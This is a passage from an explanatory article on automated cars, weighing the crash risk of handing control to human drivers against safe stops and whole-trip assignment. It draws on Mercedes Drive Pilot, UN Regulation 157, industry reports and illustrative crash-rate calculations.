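|---|---|---|---|
| Freeways by day | 9.5 million | 10 | 1.1 crashes per million |
| Snow | 0.5 million | 20 | 40 crashes per million |

If handovers cause 2 crashes per million, making all of them prevents 30 crashes and causes 20, a net reduction of 10. Handing over only in snow is the better policy because it prevents 20 and causes 1, a net reduction of 19. But a handover in snow is probably more dangerous than one on a dry freeway, so the same rate may not apply to both.

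Nobody has measured the added risk precisely enough to settle the question. By the rule of three, it would take a million handovers without a crash to show with 95 percent confidence that the added risk is below 3 crashes per million handovers. Even if none of the 1,143 takeovers in the manufacturers' reports ended in a crash, they could show only that the risk is below about 2,600 per million.

Slow drivers make it hard to meet such a low limit. On the skewed curve above, 1 percent of drivers would still not have responded after a 10-second warning, or 10,000 per million handovers. A limit of 3 crashes per million would allow no more than about one in 3,300 of those cases to end in a crash. The car therefore has to be able to stay safe when the driver doesn't respond.

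### Cars that ask the driver to take over

Level 3 cars rely on handovers during the trip. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, UN Regulation 157 requires the car to stop itself. The car normally can't begin stopping until at least 10 seconds after the request.

In late 2021 German regulators approved Mercedes' Drive Pilot, the first system approved under that regulation. Fortune (2024) reported the first American sales, in California and Nevada. It worked only in heavy daytime traffic on approved freeways, at less than 40 mph (64 km/h). The low speed makes handovers easier. A car at 64 km/h covers 178 meters in 10 seconds, compared with 333 meters at 120 km/h, so at the higher speed it must detect trouble almost twice as far ahead to give the driver the same warning time.

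Drivers using Mercedes's Drive Pilot had to take over whenever a traffic jam cleared. Drive Pilot cost €5,000 to €9,000 in Germany and $2,500 a year in the US, according to *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site 快科技. Mercedes left it out of the new S-Class in January 2026. The company's technology chief, Jörg Burzer, has since said that it plans to skip Level 3 and expects to mass-produce Level 4 cars only after 2030.

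BMW isn't offering its Level 3 system on the updated 7 Series either, citing weak demand, although development continues (Padeanu (2026), in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*). Stellantis, which owns Peugeot and Jeep, has shelved a system that never reached customers, according to 快科技's *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026). The reported reasons are high cost, narrow operating conditions and little use. These decisions are therefore better evidence of what customers will pay for than of whether handovers are safe.

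China is moving the other way. It granted its first conditional approvals for Level 3 cars in December 2025 and is working on a second batch (Global Times, *Volkswagen secures L3 testing permit as China-Germany auto innovation co-op grows*, 2026). It has also published its first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems (TechNode, *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public*, 2026). In December 2026 the car maker BYD obtained a permit to test Level 3 driving at up to 120 km/h (TechNode, *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h*, 2026). In the US, General Motors plans to extend its eyes-off system from the 2028 Escalade IQ to its large SUVs and pickups, though Walford reports no date.

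Mercedes now sells a Level 2 system, MB.Drive Assist Pro, that works on city streets as well as highways. The driver can steer while it is on, with no more effort than in ordinary driving, according to Mobility Engineering's *Riding Along With Mercedes and Its in-city Driver Assistance System*. This shared steering resembles the haptic sharing in the Michigan experiment and avoids a sudden change of control. But insurers' studies of older Level 2 systems found no clear reduction in crashes.

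A car could also shift control gradually as its own driving gets worse. *Human-Machine Adaptive Shared Control for Safe Automated Driving under Automation Degradation* (Huang, Lv and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that predicts the car's path half a second ahead and scores the risk that it will leave the safe area or hit something. As the risk rises, the system gives the person a larger share of the steering. This can help only if the person is already holding the wheel and watching.

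### Cars that stop instead

A Level 4 car has to reach a safe state without help, usually by pulling over or stopping. Nobody in the car has to take the wheel, so the passenger can be asleep, drunk or a child.

An abrupt stop can be dangerous too, especially in a fast lane, but a car that rarely stops this way can still be safer than one that often hands control to a person. Suppose a driverless car has to stop abruptly once every 10,000 miles, and each million stops adds 20 crashes. The stops then add 0.002 crashes per million miles. If another car hands over control every 10 miles, and each million handovers adds 3 crashes, the handovers add 0.3 crashes per million miles, or 150 times as many.

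A stalled car can also affect people outside it, for example by holding up a bus or a fire engine, and an event that stops many cars at once could block a whole district. An operator that avoids stoppages by having its cars keep driving through confusing situations may increase the crash rate, so regulators need to look at stoppages and crashes together.

### Choosing the driver before the trip

An operator can avoid most handovers by assigning each whole trip to either the car or a human driver. Robotaxi services already do this by accepting only trips whose entire route lies within their operating domain.

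The loss from not switching can be small. Take a daytime trip in the invented region with 3 miles in the city and 7 on a freeway. The expected crashes per million such trips are:

- Person drives all the way: 3 × 3.0 + 7 × 0.8 = 14.6
- Machine drives all the way: 3 × 1.0 + 7 × 1.0 = 10.0
- Machine drives in the city and the person on the freeway: 3 × 1.0 + 7 × 0.8 = 8.6

Letting the machine drive the whole way avoids 4.6 of the 6.0 crashes that a perfect split would avoid, and it needs no handover. The split is better only if its handover adds fewer than 1.4 crashes per million. If the route returns to the city at the end, there are two handovers, and the split is better only if they add an average of fewer than 0.7 each.

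Assigning a whole trip to one driver works less well when conditions change unexpectedly. If snow begins halfway, the car must continue, stop or find another driver. An operator can reduce the problem by refusing trips when the forecast is doubtful, though that leaves some people without a ride. If a person has to take over, the car can stop in a parking lot so that they have time to look around first. A two-minute stop matters little on a long journey but would annoy most commuters.

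### Should people and machines take turns at all?

Lipson and Kurman argue that people and software shouldn't hand control back and forth during a trip. Driving is tedious, so people stop paying attention once a machine can do it, and when two parties share a task, each may assume that the other will act. They cite a Virginia Tech study in which 12 people spent about three hours on a test track with software that kept the car in its lane and controlled its speed. With the lane-keeping on, 58 percent watched a DVD at some point and 25 percent read. Over the whole session, the drivers looked away from the road about a third of the time.

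The researchers made distraction easy in that study by supplying reading material and food, encouraging people to bring their phones, and seating a passenger beside each driver with a film playing on a laptop. Twelve people are also too few to show how common the behavior is. But Google's employees did much the same on real freeways, even though the company had told them to keep watching. Google said in a 2015 report that its tests had led it to develop cars that need no human intervention, and Waymo's record comes from that work.

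The case for taking turns is that each controller covers for the other's failures, as the Michigan pairs did with most of the hidden obstacles. Automatic emergency braking already works this way. The machine takes over for a second or two, then returns control to someone who was driving all along and doesn't have to reassess the road. Lipson and Kurman object to a car that drives until it meets something difficult and then alerts a person to take over, but they accept that people and software could share the driving if each kept clear and consistent responsibilities.

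A brief intervention by the machine requires little of the person, while a sudden request to take over requires a lot of someone who is reading. The two positions differ mainly on handovers between those extremes, such as a 15-second warning before a planned freeway exit. In this example, the machine can predict long in advance that it will need a driver, and it can slow down or park if nobody responds. Such handovers may well be safe enough, but showing that would take records from many thousands of them.

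Even when handovers are safe, people lose practice at driving. In the invented region, people drive only on daytime freeways and in snow, while the machine does all the city driving. The human rate of 5 crashes per million miles in snow comes from people who drive in all conditions. Someone who has hardly driven for months may do much worse, and by then the machine could be the better driver in snow too.
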